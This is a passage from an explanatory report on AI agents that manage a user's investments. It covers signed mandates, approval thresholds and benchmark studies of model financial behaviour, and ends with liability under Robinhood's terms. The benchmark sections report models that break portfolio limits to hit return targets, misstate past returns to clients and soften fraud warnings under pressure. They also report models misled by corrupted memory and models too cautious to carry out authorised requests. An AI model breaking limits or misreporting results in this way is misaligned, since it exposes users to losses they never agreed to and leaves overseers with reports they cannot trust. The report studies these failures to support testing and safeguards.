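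### Signed mandates and permissions outside the model

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a way for a merchant to check that a user really authorised an agent's purchase. It uses digital signatures, which a person creates with a secret key and which stop matching if anyone changes the signed text. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes the process. When the user is present, it runs roughly like this:

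1. The merchant creates a checkout with the items and the price.
2. The user signs a checkout mandate, which covers the purchase, and a payment mandate, which covers the payment.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. The company checks it and returns a payment credential.
4. The agent gives the merchant the credential and the checkout mandate. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the checkout it created, and starts the payment.
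5. Receipts record the purchase and the payment, and either side can use them in a dispute.

A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance. These limit, for example, which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes an earlier version, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The agent first asks the user to authorise a maximum price, a size and a colour.

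Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops security standards. The alliance is reviewing it together with a related system from Mastercard. Both are for purchases, so a broker would have to adapt them for share orders. A signature also does not prove that the user understood what they signed. Someone could validly sign a mandate to invest everything in a leveraged fund without knowing what a leveraged fund is.

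Brokers can apply the same idea with *scoped permissions*, which work only for particular actions and expire at a set time. Gong and colleagues propose a design in which the model can't issue these permissions to itself. For the $4,700 order, it could work like this:

1. The model drafts an order that states the stock, the amount, the account and the highest acceptable price.
2. A separate program with fixed rules compares the order with the mandate and finds that it needs the user's confirmation.
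3. That program shows the user the order and the possible loss. The model doesn't write this screen, because it might describe the order wrongly.
4. If the user confirms, the program issues a permission that covers this exact order, works once and expires that day.
5. The broker's system checks the permission before it trades. If the model has changed the amount to $14,700, the check fails.

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 48 invented cases from treasury management, trade finance, lending and investment. In 36 of them, the authorisation was faulty, for example because the amount was too large, the recipient had changed, or the agent was trying to reuse an old permission. A system that gave the agent direct access to payments carried out all 36. A system that checked the rules in the same software layer that ran the agent let 20 through. The prototype, which checked them in a separate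 program, let none through. All three systems completed the eight legitimate transactions.

The test did not use a language model. Gong and colleagues note that a perfect score is expected when a check is mandatory. The result shows that the program catches the errors its designers wrote rules for, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would make them. The program also wouldn't stop a bad order that the user had approved.

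### An approval ladder for the $40,000 example

The agent should ask for more as the possible harm increases. The table gives a starting point for the user's $23,500.

| Action | What the agent needs | What it shows the user first | When the permission ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the 33% equity share | Nothing new | Nothing, but it lists the trade in a monthly summary | With the mandate |
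| Switch to another broad fund with similar risk | No objection within 30 days of a notice | Both funds' holdings and fees, and any tax on the sale | After the switch |
| Put $4,700 into one stock | Confirmation | The loss if the company fails, and the loss in a bad year | At the end of the trading day |
| Sell all equities | Confirmation | What the user gains or loses if prices fall further or recover | At the end of the trading day |
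| Borrow to invest, or buy options or leveraged funds | A separate mandate, a 24-hour wait and a second confirmation | The largest possible loss, including any debt left over | After three months |

FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts offers a precedent for treating a user's silence as consent to a new fund. A broker may move customers in bulk from one money-market fund to another, for example after a merger, unless they object. It must first send them a comparison of the funds' fees and wait at least 30 days. Silence is acceptable here because the two funds are so similar. It would not be enough for a move to a riskier fund, since many users won't read the notice.

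If a single stock has the 35% volatility assumed earlier and the same expected return as the market, the user has about a 1-in-20 chance of losing $2,300 or more in a year. The agent should show this figure next to the $4,700. It should also count all the user's individual stocks together.

Small, specific orders don't need this treatment. Roberts gives the example of a user who types "Buy $200 of Ford stock". The user has named the stock and the amount and can't lose more than $200, so the agent should simply buy it.

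**Leverage.** Suppose the user wants to borrow $7,800 to double the amount in the index fund. A 40% fall would then cost $6,240 instead of $3,120. After a 60% fall, the shares would be worth $6,240 and the user would still owe $7,800. The separate mandate should therefore limit the loan and include the margin-call instructions described earlier.

A day's wait costs very little by comparison. The extra $7,800 in shares would earn on average about $390 a year more than it would in savings, or roughly a dollar a day, before subtracting the loan's higher interest. When the mandate expires, the agent should take out no new loans and ask the user about the existing one. It shouldn't sell the shares automatically, because the mandate might expire during a crash.

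### "Grow it faster"

Suppose the user types only "grow it faster". The user has the authority to change the default, but this instruction doesn't specify an investment, an amount, an acceptable loss or an end date. The agent should treat it as a request for a proposal and keep the default until the user accepts one.

The message is still evidence of the user's risk aversion, g. Earlier, the agent thought values of 2, 4 and 8 were equally likely. If such a message would come from half of users with g = 2, a fifth of those with g = 4 and a twentieth of those with g = 8, the average g falls from 4.67 to about 2.9. The formula then gives an equity share of about 53%, or $12,400.

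The agent can therefore offer to move another $4,600 from savings into the same index fund. It should explain that this would earn about $230 more a year on average and raise the loss in a 40% fall from about $3,100 to $5,000. It should also check whether the savings account still pays a competitive rate, since a better rate would earn more without any market risk.

When a user asks for higher returns, the agent shouldn't propose a leveraged fund or a single stock. The user hasn't asked to take company-specific risk, which adds nothing to the expected return. If the user rejects the agent's proposal as too cautious, the agent can ask how much they are willing to lose and explain the other options.

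### Selling everything after a fall

The default is to keep 33% in equities, which means buying shares after a fall. An agent that interprets the default as "take less risk" might instead sell all the user's shares after a crash, which would be a departure.

An agent that sells a user's investments because it has read alarming news exposes the user to variance from its own conduct, which they never agreed to. When the user asks for the sale, the agent should find out whether their circumstances have changed. A user who has just lost their job may need the cash, in which case the agent should make the sale and update the mandate.

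If a user wants to sell simply because they are frightened, the agent should show them the figures for both outcomes. After a 30% fall, selling the remaining $5,460 of shares would avoid a loss of about $1,640 if prices fell another 30%, but would miss a gain of $2,340 if they returned to their old level. The agent can suggest waiting a day or selling half, but it shouldn't insist. A forced delay could be expensive for a user who urgently needs money, and selling, unlike leverage, can't leave the user in debt.

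### How many approvals people will read

People stop reading messages they see too often, which is a problem if an agent asks the user to approve everything. Waystone's *The FCA’s new financial promotions regime for high-risk investments* reports that FCA research found the standard "Capital at Risk" warning ineffective, and that people saw it as "wallpaper". That research was about warnings in advertisements, so it is only indirect evidence about approving an agent's trades. I expect the problem to be worse with approvals, because the user has to tap a button to get what they asked for, and nearly every request will be fine.

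Suppose an agent places 500 orders a year and five of them are mistakes. If the user has to approve all 500, they may pay so little attention that they miss four of the five mistakes. If the agent instead asks about only the 20 most unusual orders, which include four of the mistakes, and the user reads these carefully enough to catch 80% of the mistakes among them, fewer than two get through on average. The rates are invented, but they show how asking less often can protect the user better, provided the rules for choosing the 20 orders pick out most of the mistakes.

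How the agent asks for authorisation also matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people rely less on bad AI advice when the system makes them think before accepting it, though they find such a system less convenient. An agent could ask the user to type the amount they might lose before it places a $4,700 order, but the same step would only annoy them for a $200 order.

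### Which decisions people want to keep

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each participant judged one task from each of nine areas of life. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted AI to do the entire task, 18.7% wanted it to do none of it, and the rest wanted something in between. The share who wanted no AI involvement was higher in only one other area, mental health and emotional support (31.8%).

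Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted an AI to act autonomously but also wanted to "approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before booking one. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have wanted a veto without mentioning it.

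The participants were describing imaginary agents, and 62% had a positive view of AI, so the general public may be more reluctant. Even within this group, answers vary too much for one set of approval limits to suit everyone. The agent should let users change the limits when they set it up. Lowering a limit should take effect at once, but raising one should need the same confirmation as the trades it would allow.

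### Users drawn to fraudulent investments

A user may be eager to authorise a departure because someone has deceived them. A chatbot that tends to agree with users might then drop its warnings. Powdthavee (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, using seven models, 12 investment scenarios and 3,360 conversations. Some of the simulated investors asked for an honest assessment, while others were already enthusiastic. The investors then pressed the model further, for example by claiming to have done their own research. In a separate experiment, 1,201 people played the adviser.

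None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, compared with 13% to 14% of the people. Enthusiasm from the investor made the models' warnings very slightly stronger. Under further pressure, the models reversed themselves in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

Some models softened their warnings under pressure. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o mini's warnings started above 4 and fell by an average of 2.3 points in the second reply. In one conversation, it dropped the warning entirely and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger.

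The human advisers were members of the public, so the study doesn't show that models are better than professionals. The models were also older and only gave advice, whereas an agent with access to an account could give a good warning and still send the money.

The models also endorsed low-risk investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund and a government bond fund, less often than the people did (44% of the time, compared with 78%). An agent that refused every investment its model didn't endorse would block more than half of these sensible choices.

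### When the user wants to speculate

Suppose the user has seen the figures and confirmed the $4,700 order, but the agent still thinks it is a bad idea. On the earlier assumptions, moving that money from the index fund into one stock leaves a user with average risk aversion worse off by about $200 a year, and a bold user by about $85. Many hobbies cost more than that, and the user may enjoy following the company. The user may also know the industry well, and doesn't have to explain the choice to the agent.

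An agent that keeps arguing also does harm, because it delays the order, makes its later warnings easier to ignore, and may drive the user to an app with no safeguards. The FCA wrote in a consultation on crypto that regulation shouldn't try to "get rid of all risk".

The case for stepping in is strongest when the user can't afford the loss. Slaughter and May's *Consumer investments in 2026* reports an FCA finding that around a quarter of people with high-risk investments couldn't withstand the potential losses. The law firm adds that notifications and leaderboards in trading apps can encourage excessive risk-taking, so a user's choice to speculate may be partly due to the app's design. The FCA also found that some people with a high tolerance for risk invest too cautiously.

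I think the user's risk capacity should determine how hard the agent makes it to speculate, and the agent should otherwise follow the user's tastes. The user in the example would still have $29,300 after losing all $4,700, so one clear warning is enough. If the same order would use up the user's emergency savings, the agent should ask how the user would pay the rent after a loss, and wait a day before placing it. If the user still wants the stock, the agent should buy it.

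Fraud is different because the user has agreed to something that doesn't exist. If the agent has specific evidence of fraud, such as a promise of 40% a year with no risk, it should explain the evidence and decline to send the money. A high chance of loss is not by itself evidence of fraud. The user can still make the payment personally, so a mistaken refusal delays the investment but doesn't prevent it.

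Once the agent has bought the chip stock, it should record the user's decision and stop raising the subject. The agent has reason to bring it up again if the user loses their job or the stock grows from 20% of the portfolio to 40%.

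## Testing whether an agent keeps to the default

A developer can write the default into an agent's instructions, but the language model that runs the agent may still recommend a different portfolio or break a limit. Some researchers have tested the advice models give, and others have put models in charge of simulated accounts and recorded what the models did.

### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2

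Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, their program picked a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the reply into dollar amounts. The program then drew that year's pay and market returns.

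Most of the advice followed ordinary good practice. Only 6% of the participants mentioned keeping cash readily available, but 83% of the replies did. Over 99% of the simulated people ended up owning equities, mostly through diversified funds. Those who also held individual stocks or assets such as gold and crypto typically had only 2% to 3% of their wealth in each.

Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that the advice, which averages an equity share of about 65%, suits someone with a risk aversion, g, of 5.2. The earlier formula gives that person an equity share of only 30%, slightly below the 33% default. Much of the gap between 65% and 30% probably comes from future wages, which their model includes and the formula leaves out.

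GPT-5.2's advice was much worse at keeping the equity share steady. When the market changed a person's equity share, the advice left almost all of the change in place, whereas households in an earlier study reversed about half of it. If the $7,800 of equities in the $40,000 example rose by 50%, the user's share would drift from 33% to 43%. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model usually advises people on where to put new savings and gives little advice on moving existing ones. A much more detailed prompt didn't help, so a developer should use ordinary software to calculate the rebalancing trades.

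The advice was also poor after a job loss. When a simulated person lost their job, their income fell by roughly half, and the advice was to cut spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. With the detailed prompt, the recommended cut was smaller.

To test for bias, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The female label lowered the recommended share of risky assets by 0.54 percentage points, which is only about $127 on $23,500. Prompts that women had written lowered it by another 0.92 points, regardless of the label. Any developer can run the same kind of test by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the portfolio and checking whether it does.

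One of the paper's examples shows why testing the advice isn't enough. A 22-year-old with no savings was advised to build an emergency fund of $1,000, grow it to three to six months of essential expenses, and then invest. GPT-5 Mini turned this into $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in equities. The equities alone were worth about three months of the person's spending, so most of the emergency fund was in the stock market. An agent also has to turn advice into orders, so a test should examine the orders.

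### Models compared with human advisers

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) summarises a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. For each client, they chose one of seven portfolios, ranging from very cautious to very risky.

Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, and they adjusted less to differences between clients. With the most cautious combination of model and prompt, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation. A 1% annual fee would reduce the advisers' figure to about £190,300. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them.

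King's Business School reports that the extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. That finding depends on what the researchers assumed about the seven portfolios. In *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier version of the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) estimated that moving one step towards safety lowers returns by about 1 percentage point a year and changes ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 points. Caution is much more worthwhile under the assumptions used earlier for the $23,500, where giving up 1 point of expected return by moving money from equities to savings lowers volatility by 3.6 points.

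The human advisers are also an imperfect benchmark. They answered in late 2019 and early 2020, when interest rates were much lower and cash was less attractive. Baeckström and Matkovskyy also found that advisers with more equities in their own portfolios tended to report more equities in their real clients' portfolios. A model that disagrees with these advisers may be correcting their bias or being too cautious.

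### Which facts change the advice

A model can mention every detail about a client in its explanation and still base the portfolio on just one. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested this with 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, debts, investment timeline and other characteristics varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, index funds and cryptocurrency.

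The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. Stated risk tolerance contributed the most. For the share in equities, it accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The paper's summary gives a range of 57% to 88% across most models. Requiring the models to search the web first lowered the figure for three of them and raised it for GPT-5.4 Mini.

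Ross and Lo conclude that the models don't give properly individualized advice. Their evidence is strong for GPT-4o and weaker for the other models. Weighting risk tolerance heavily isn't wrong in itself, since the earlier formula gives a rich user and a poor user with the same g the same equity share. The danger arises when a client calls themselves aggressive but needs the money next year. A developer should test the agent on such clients directly, because an average over 1,000 clients can hide its errors on them.

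The $40,000 example has the opposite problem, since the user says nothing about risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) examined what models assume in that case. They told three models to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a broker's questionnaire, and repeated this 100 times with each model. They then added one detail about the investor at a time. The table gives the average risk-tolerance scores, with higher scores for bolder investors.

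| What the prompt revealed about the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Average wealth | 19.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Some investing experience | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

When the prompt gave no further details, GPT-4o and Gemini scored almost the same as they did for someone with some investing experience. For a person with no experience, all three models' scores fell by more than half. An agent that makes the same assumption about a user who doesn't mention their experience would take too much risk with a beginner's money. The word "investor" in the prompt may have suggested experience, so a developer should repeat the test with the words that users type.

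Gemini's scores were the same in all 100 runs, while GPT-4o's varied the most. Gemini therefore had lower conduct variance than GPT-4o on this task, although a model can also make the same wrong assumption every time. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How training changes a model's appetite for risk

Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest can change how they invest. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models, then trained five of them further on 178 pairs of good and bad answers to questions about ethics and helpfulness. For every 10% rise in a model's score on such questions, its appetite for risk fell by 2% to 8%.

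The change was largest in Mistral 7B, a small model that began with few ethical safeguards. In one task, the model could bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average. Mistral bet $5.65 before the training and $1.05 after it.

Another task offered a stock market fund with an average return of 9.08% and a volatility of 17.93%, or a bond returning 4.25%. After training, Mistral's allocation to the fund fell from 58% to 35%, even though the training examples weren't about investing. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to a rise in g from about 2.6 to 4.3.

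Telling the newly trained Mistral to love risk didn't fully undo the effect. It still put only 39% into the fund and bet nothing in the betting task. An agent whose model is too cautious could likewise fail to carry out a user's request for a bolder portfolio, even though the user has authorised it. The same training had much less left to change in GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on the ethics questions.

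Researchers still disagree about whether models have fixed attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that some do, across tasks as different as steering a drone and choosing a portfolio. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, but that the models' preferences changed with the wording of the prompt. Both papers could be right if rewording a prompt changes how cautious each model is but usually doesn't change which models are more cautious than others. In that case, a developer can't measure a model's risk aversion once and rely on the number.

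Buchanan and Foster also found that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. That could help a developer whose model strays from the default, but it's simpler to calculate the equity share outside the model and have the agent apply it.

### Older portfolios and conflicting results

*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) reported different faults in earlier tests, which sent 270 requests for advice on investing $10,000 to ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and an early Gemini. Over 93% of the recommended equities were American, compared with 59% in a world index fund. More than half of the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds, and the portfolios had higher fees than the index fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar faults.

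A better prompt helped somewhat. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the American share fell to about 80%. When they wrote only that they didn't want to pay management fees, more than 48% of the money still went into single stocks or active funds.

GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds suggests that models have improved since then, but part of the difference may come from the questions. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of investments with ticker symbols, which invites a list of stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues used whatever their participants wrote, and fewer than 3% of participants named a particular security.

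The studies also differ in what they count as a mistake:

| Study | Models | Clients | Comparison | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winder and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot, early Gemini | Nine combinations of age and risk appetite | World index fund | Concentrated and costly portfolios |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Simulated American savers | Theory of lifetime saving | Sensible portfolios with almost no rebalancing |
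| King's Business School | Nine models | Ten wealthy fictional clients | 190 human advisers | Most models more cautious than the advisers |
| Ross and Lo | GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models | 1,000 invented profiles | Use of the client's full circumstances | Heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance |

A portfolio can be both too cautious and badly diversified, for example with 80% in cash and 20% in one stock. The claims that AI advice is too cautious and that it is too risky can therefore both be true, and a developer has to test for both faults. None of these studies gave a model a four-word instruction and access to an account with $40,000 and a card debt.

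### Breaking limits to reach a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests models on its own benchmark, EconSafeBench. In each of the 828 cases, a model manages a portfolio, quotes prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. The model acts through software tools, for example by placing a trade, and the benchmark checks whether the action broke a rule. A separate language model judges the few kinds of case that depend on wording, such as a report that plays down a loss.

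Each type of case comes in up to three versions. In the first, the model has a goal, such as a return target, and nobody asks it to break a rule. In the second, the user asks it to break one. In the third, someone else in the story, such as a manager, pressures it to. Overall, the eight models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

The most relevant rule for a savings agent limits how much of a portfolio can go into one risky asset. The table shows how often each model's trades broke this rule. The last column comes from a longer test described below.

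| Model | Return target only | Pressure from someone else | User asks for a breach | Rising target, last ten periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 42% | 0% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 38% | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 12% | 0% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 17% | 0% | 60% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
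| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 81% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4-mini never broke the limit when the user asked it to, but it did so in 92% of its trades when it had a return target and no such request. A request to exceed the limit may draw the model's attention to the limit in a way that a return target does not. A developer who tests only whether an agent refuses improper requests would miss this failure.

The pattern doesn't hold for every rule. When given only a cost target, GPT-5.4 never set a wage below the legal minimum, but when the user asked it to, 44% of the wages it set were illegal. For o3-mini, the share of illegal wages rose from 3% to 100%. Developers therefore need to test each limit they care about both with only a target and with a user request to break the limit.

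Results were better when the model worked for a firm that was behind on its sales target and could catch up by selling a client something riskier than the client wanted. Seven of the eight models never made such a sale when nobody asked them to break the rule against it. However, when a client mentioned a competitor's higher returns, the models misstated their own product's past returns in 31% to 71% of cases without being asked to. An agent should take the performance figures in its reports to the user directly from the broker's records.

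In the longer test, each model managed a portfolio for 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods. The return target rose every ten periods, except in a control run, where it stayed at its first level. All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods, and throughout the control run. Once the target was too high to reach with a permitted trade, seven models broke the limit in at least 90% of their trades over the next ten periods. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%, although its rate in the single-decision test was 2%.

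The control run is good evidence for Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the target caused the breaches. The task is artificial because the agent could meet the target only by breaking the rule, but users also set unreachable targets. Under the earlier assumptions, the default in the $40,000 example earns about 5.7% a year on average, and an all-equity portfolio earns 9%. An agent told to "make 15% this year" can't expect to do that without borrowing or a lucky stock.

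The agent should treat such a target as it would treat "grow it faster", as a request for a proposal, and tell the user how much it can earn on average under the mandate. Newer models may do better on this benchmark, but GPT-5.4's results show that a model can look safe in a short test and fail a longer one.

### Misleading memories

An agent that works for months needs a memory of its user, and that memory can be wrong. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle misleading memories in seven areas, including finance and health care. Each model received stored notes, some correct and some misleading. The misleading notes were mostly accurate but left out a warning or turned one good experience into a general rule. The model then answered three related questions in a row, and each answer was added to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts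 and criticised careful answers.

Most models did badly. Across all the areas, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 89% of the first questions and 92% of the third. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 85% to 89% with the user's comments and fell slightly, from 84% to 81%, without them. A developer should expect far lower rates in ordinary use, because the researchers had filled the memories with misleading notes. Models without any memory were significantly safer, which suggests the notes caused much of the harm.

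Something similar could happen with investments. Suppose the user confirms one $4,700 purchase of a chip stock, the price jumps, and the user writes "great call". If the agent stores only that the user liked buying chip stocks, it may later treat that note as a standing preference. But the user was praising a lucky outcome, and the note omits that the permission covered only one trade.

Adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered the first-round failure rate of one large model, Qwen3-235B, from 77% to 49%. Also giving it a tool for correcting its memory lowered the rate to 20%. The same measures helped much less in a second set of tests, where the memory held records of past procedures. With both measures, the model still failed in about 70% of those cases.

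A separate test should cover outdated facts. For example, the mandate may record that the user had a steady job in March, but the user's salary stopped arriving in August. An agent that checks its notes against the accounts should notice this and ask about the job before it buys anything.

### A test for the $40,000 example

A developer can combine these methods into one test. The test needs simulated accounts with the same tools and limits as the real ones, and the developer should write down the correct behaviour before running it.

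One test starts with a complete user profile and deletes one fact at a time. In the complete profile, the user has a steady income, no large expenses ahead, and a known tolerance for losses, and has given the agent permission to pay the card and invest.

| What the developer changes | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the user's tolerance for losses | Keep 33% of the $23,500 in equities |
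| Delete when the user needs the money | Buy nothing that can fall in value |
| Delete income and dependants | Buy nothing that can fall in value |
| Delete the permission to act | Give advice and place no orders |
| Swap the user's stated gender | Keep the same portfolio |

The agent fails if removing a fact about the user makes it take more risk. The developer should also test cases where the user's preferences and needs conflict, such as when a user loves risk but needs money for a house deposit in the spring.

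The developer should repeat each case, starting every run in a new session and varying the wording of the instruction in some of them. The developer can then use the standard deviation of the equity share as the error in the earlier loss formula. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points costs a user with the average g about $4 a year on the $23,500, and one of 10 points costs $18. A small spread is therefore acceptable if the agent holds the right kind of fund.

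The equity share alone can't confirm that. Suppose one run puts 33% into an index fund and another puts 33% into a single stock, with the rest in savings both times. Ross and Lo used a measure that detects the difference. For each holding, take the smaller of the two shares and add these up, then divide by the sum of the larger shares. Here that is

67 / (67 + 33 + 33) = 0.50

The similarity score ranges from 0 for portfolios with nothing in common to 1 for identical portfolios. Ross and Lo wanted low scores because they compared different clients, but a developer who repeats the same case wants scores close to 1.

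The developer should count unauthorised actions from the log of the simulated broker or bank, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Runs in which the agent does nothing need a separate count. Doing nothing is right when a request is improper but wrong when the rent is due, and it also lowers the overall violation rate. When a user asked for wages below the legal minimum, for example, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of runs, so its violation rate was 57% of the runs in which it acted but only 17% of all runs.

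The simulation should run for at least 30 months and put pressure on the agent to abandon the default. The user could ask for a return of 5% at first, 9% after ten months and 14% after twenty, while a control run keeps the target at 5%. On the earlier assumptions, the default can return 5% on average. A 9% return would require putting everything in equities, and 14% would require borrowing or holding a stock that happens to do very well. Other runs could include a 40% fall in share prices, a job loss, a misleading note in the agent's memory, or a software crash that erases the current session.

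### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without an unauthorised action. If its true rate of such actions is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an agent breaks the rules in 1% of runs, its chance of completing 300 runs without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually report the highest violation rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time, which is just under 1% for 300 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this rate.

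A 1% failure rate is far too high for an agent that manages money. If it applied to each of 500 orders a year, the user could expect five unauthorised actions. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one case usually aren't. If a model misreads a particular instruction, it may misread it every time. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 cases with ten runs each, and let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same case. The effective number of runs is

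300 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is about 5.5%. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the highest plausible rate is about 10%. Adding new cases is therefore more useful than repeating existing ones.

The same arithmetic applies to published benchmarks. EconSafeBench has about 16 cases for each combination of rule and pressure, and Ling and colleagues ran each case three times. If all 48 runs were independent, a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. If the three runs of a case always gave the same result, there would be only 16 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

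Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs when failures are rare. A handful of runs is enough to tell a model that breaks a limit 2% of the time from one that breaks it 92% of the time. But an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 independent runs of each version. Measuring the spread of equity shares takes far fewer runs. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, fifty are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%.

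Even 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how an agent will behave in situations the test left out, or with a new version of the model. Robinhood has about 200,000 customers with agent accounts. If each agent placed one order a week and 0.1% of orders were unauthorised, this would affect 200 customers a week. A developer should use tests to find faults and choose between models, and rely on the broker's or bank's limits to stop the failures the tests miss.

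## Who is responsible when an agent takes too much risk

Suppose the user in the $40,000 example deposits the $23,500 with a broker and connects an agent. Under its mandate, the agent should put $7,800 into a broad index fund and keep the rest in savings. The agent instead buys $7,800 of a single chip stock without asking. Over the next month, the stock falls by half and the index fund falls by 10%. The user has lost $3,900 but would have lost $780 under the default, so the agent's departure from it cost $3,120.

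Four parties could bear the cost when an agent takes too much risk. In the United States the user probably would, because the duties of the other three are narrow or disputed.

| Party | Duty now | What is disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Under the broker's terms, watch the account and accept the agent's trades as their own | Whether those terms settle the matter when the agent broke the mandate |
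| Broker | Execute orders properly, keep records and supervise its own business | Whether it must check an agent's orders or act in the user's best interest |
| Agent provider | Keep its contract and not deceive customers; a registered adviser also owes a fiduciary duty | Whether choosing trades for a user makes it an adviser or a broker |
| Model developer | Keep its contract and not deceive customers | Whether it is liable for losses its model causes in another company's product |

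One company can have two of these roles. If the user connects ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both agent provider and model developer. With Robinhood's built-in agents, the broker also provides the agent.

### Robinhood's terms

Robinhood tells customers who connect their own agents that "all investment decisions are yours". It says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" those agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders.

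The agent's account is self-directed, meaning the customer makes the decisions. Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. If Robinhood recommended neither the agent nor the chip stock, it has a strong argument that the rule doesn't cover the trade.

The terms can't remove every duty, because American securities law voids any contract clause that waives compliance with it. For example, Robinhood must still seek the best available price for the order. But that duty doesn't help a user whose agent bought the wrong stock.

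Robinhood also promises that its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do, compare it with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. The user in the example could use that record as evidence, although the promise doesn't include compensation.

According to Roberts, Robinhood doesn't consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and it likens an agent's suggestions and actions to those of a friend or the internet. The comparison is weaker for the built-in agents, since Robinhood chooses which models to offer and connects them to its trading system, while a friend usually can't trade from the user's account.

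Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested a built-in agent before its release, similarly states that the user is responsible for every trade, and even for market manipulation by the agent that the user did not intend. It also states that the agent is not an investment adviser and that an outside model generates its output. The terms for ordinary customers may differ.

According to Robinhood's *Cortex Assistant Disclosure*, an older assistant could fill in an order, but the order wasn't placed until the user confirmed it on a final screen. This gave Robinhood a better argument, because a user who has seen and confirmed an order for a chip stock can hardly claim that the agent bought it without permission.

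### Who counts as the adviser

Under American law, an investment adviser is roughly anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Publishers of general advice are exempt, but an agent that reads one user's accounts and picks stocks for that user gives more personal advice.

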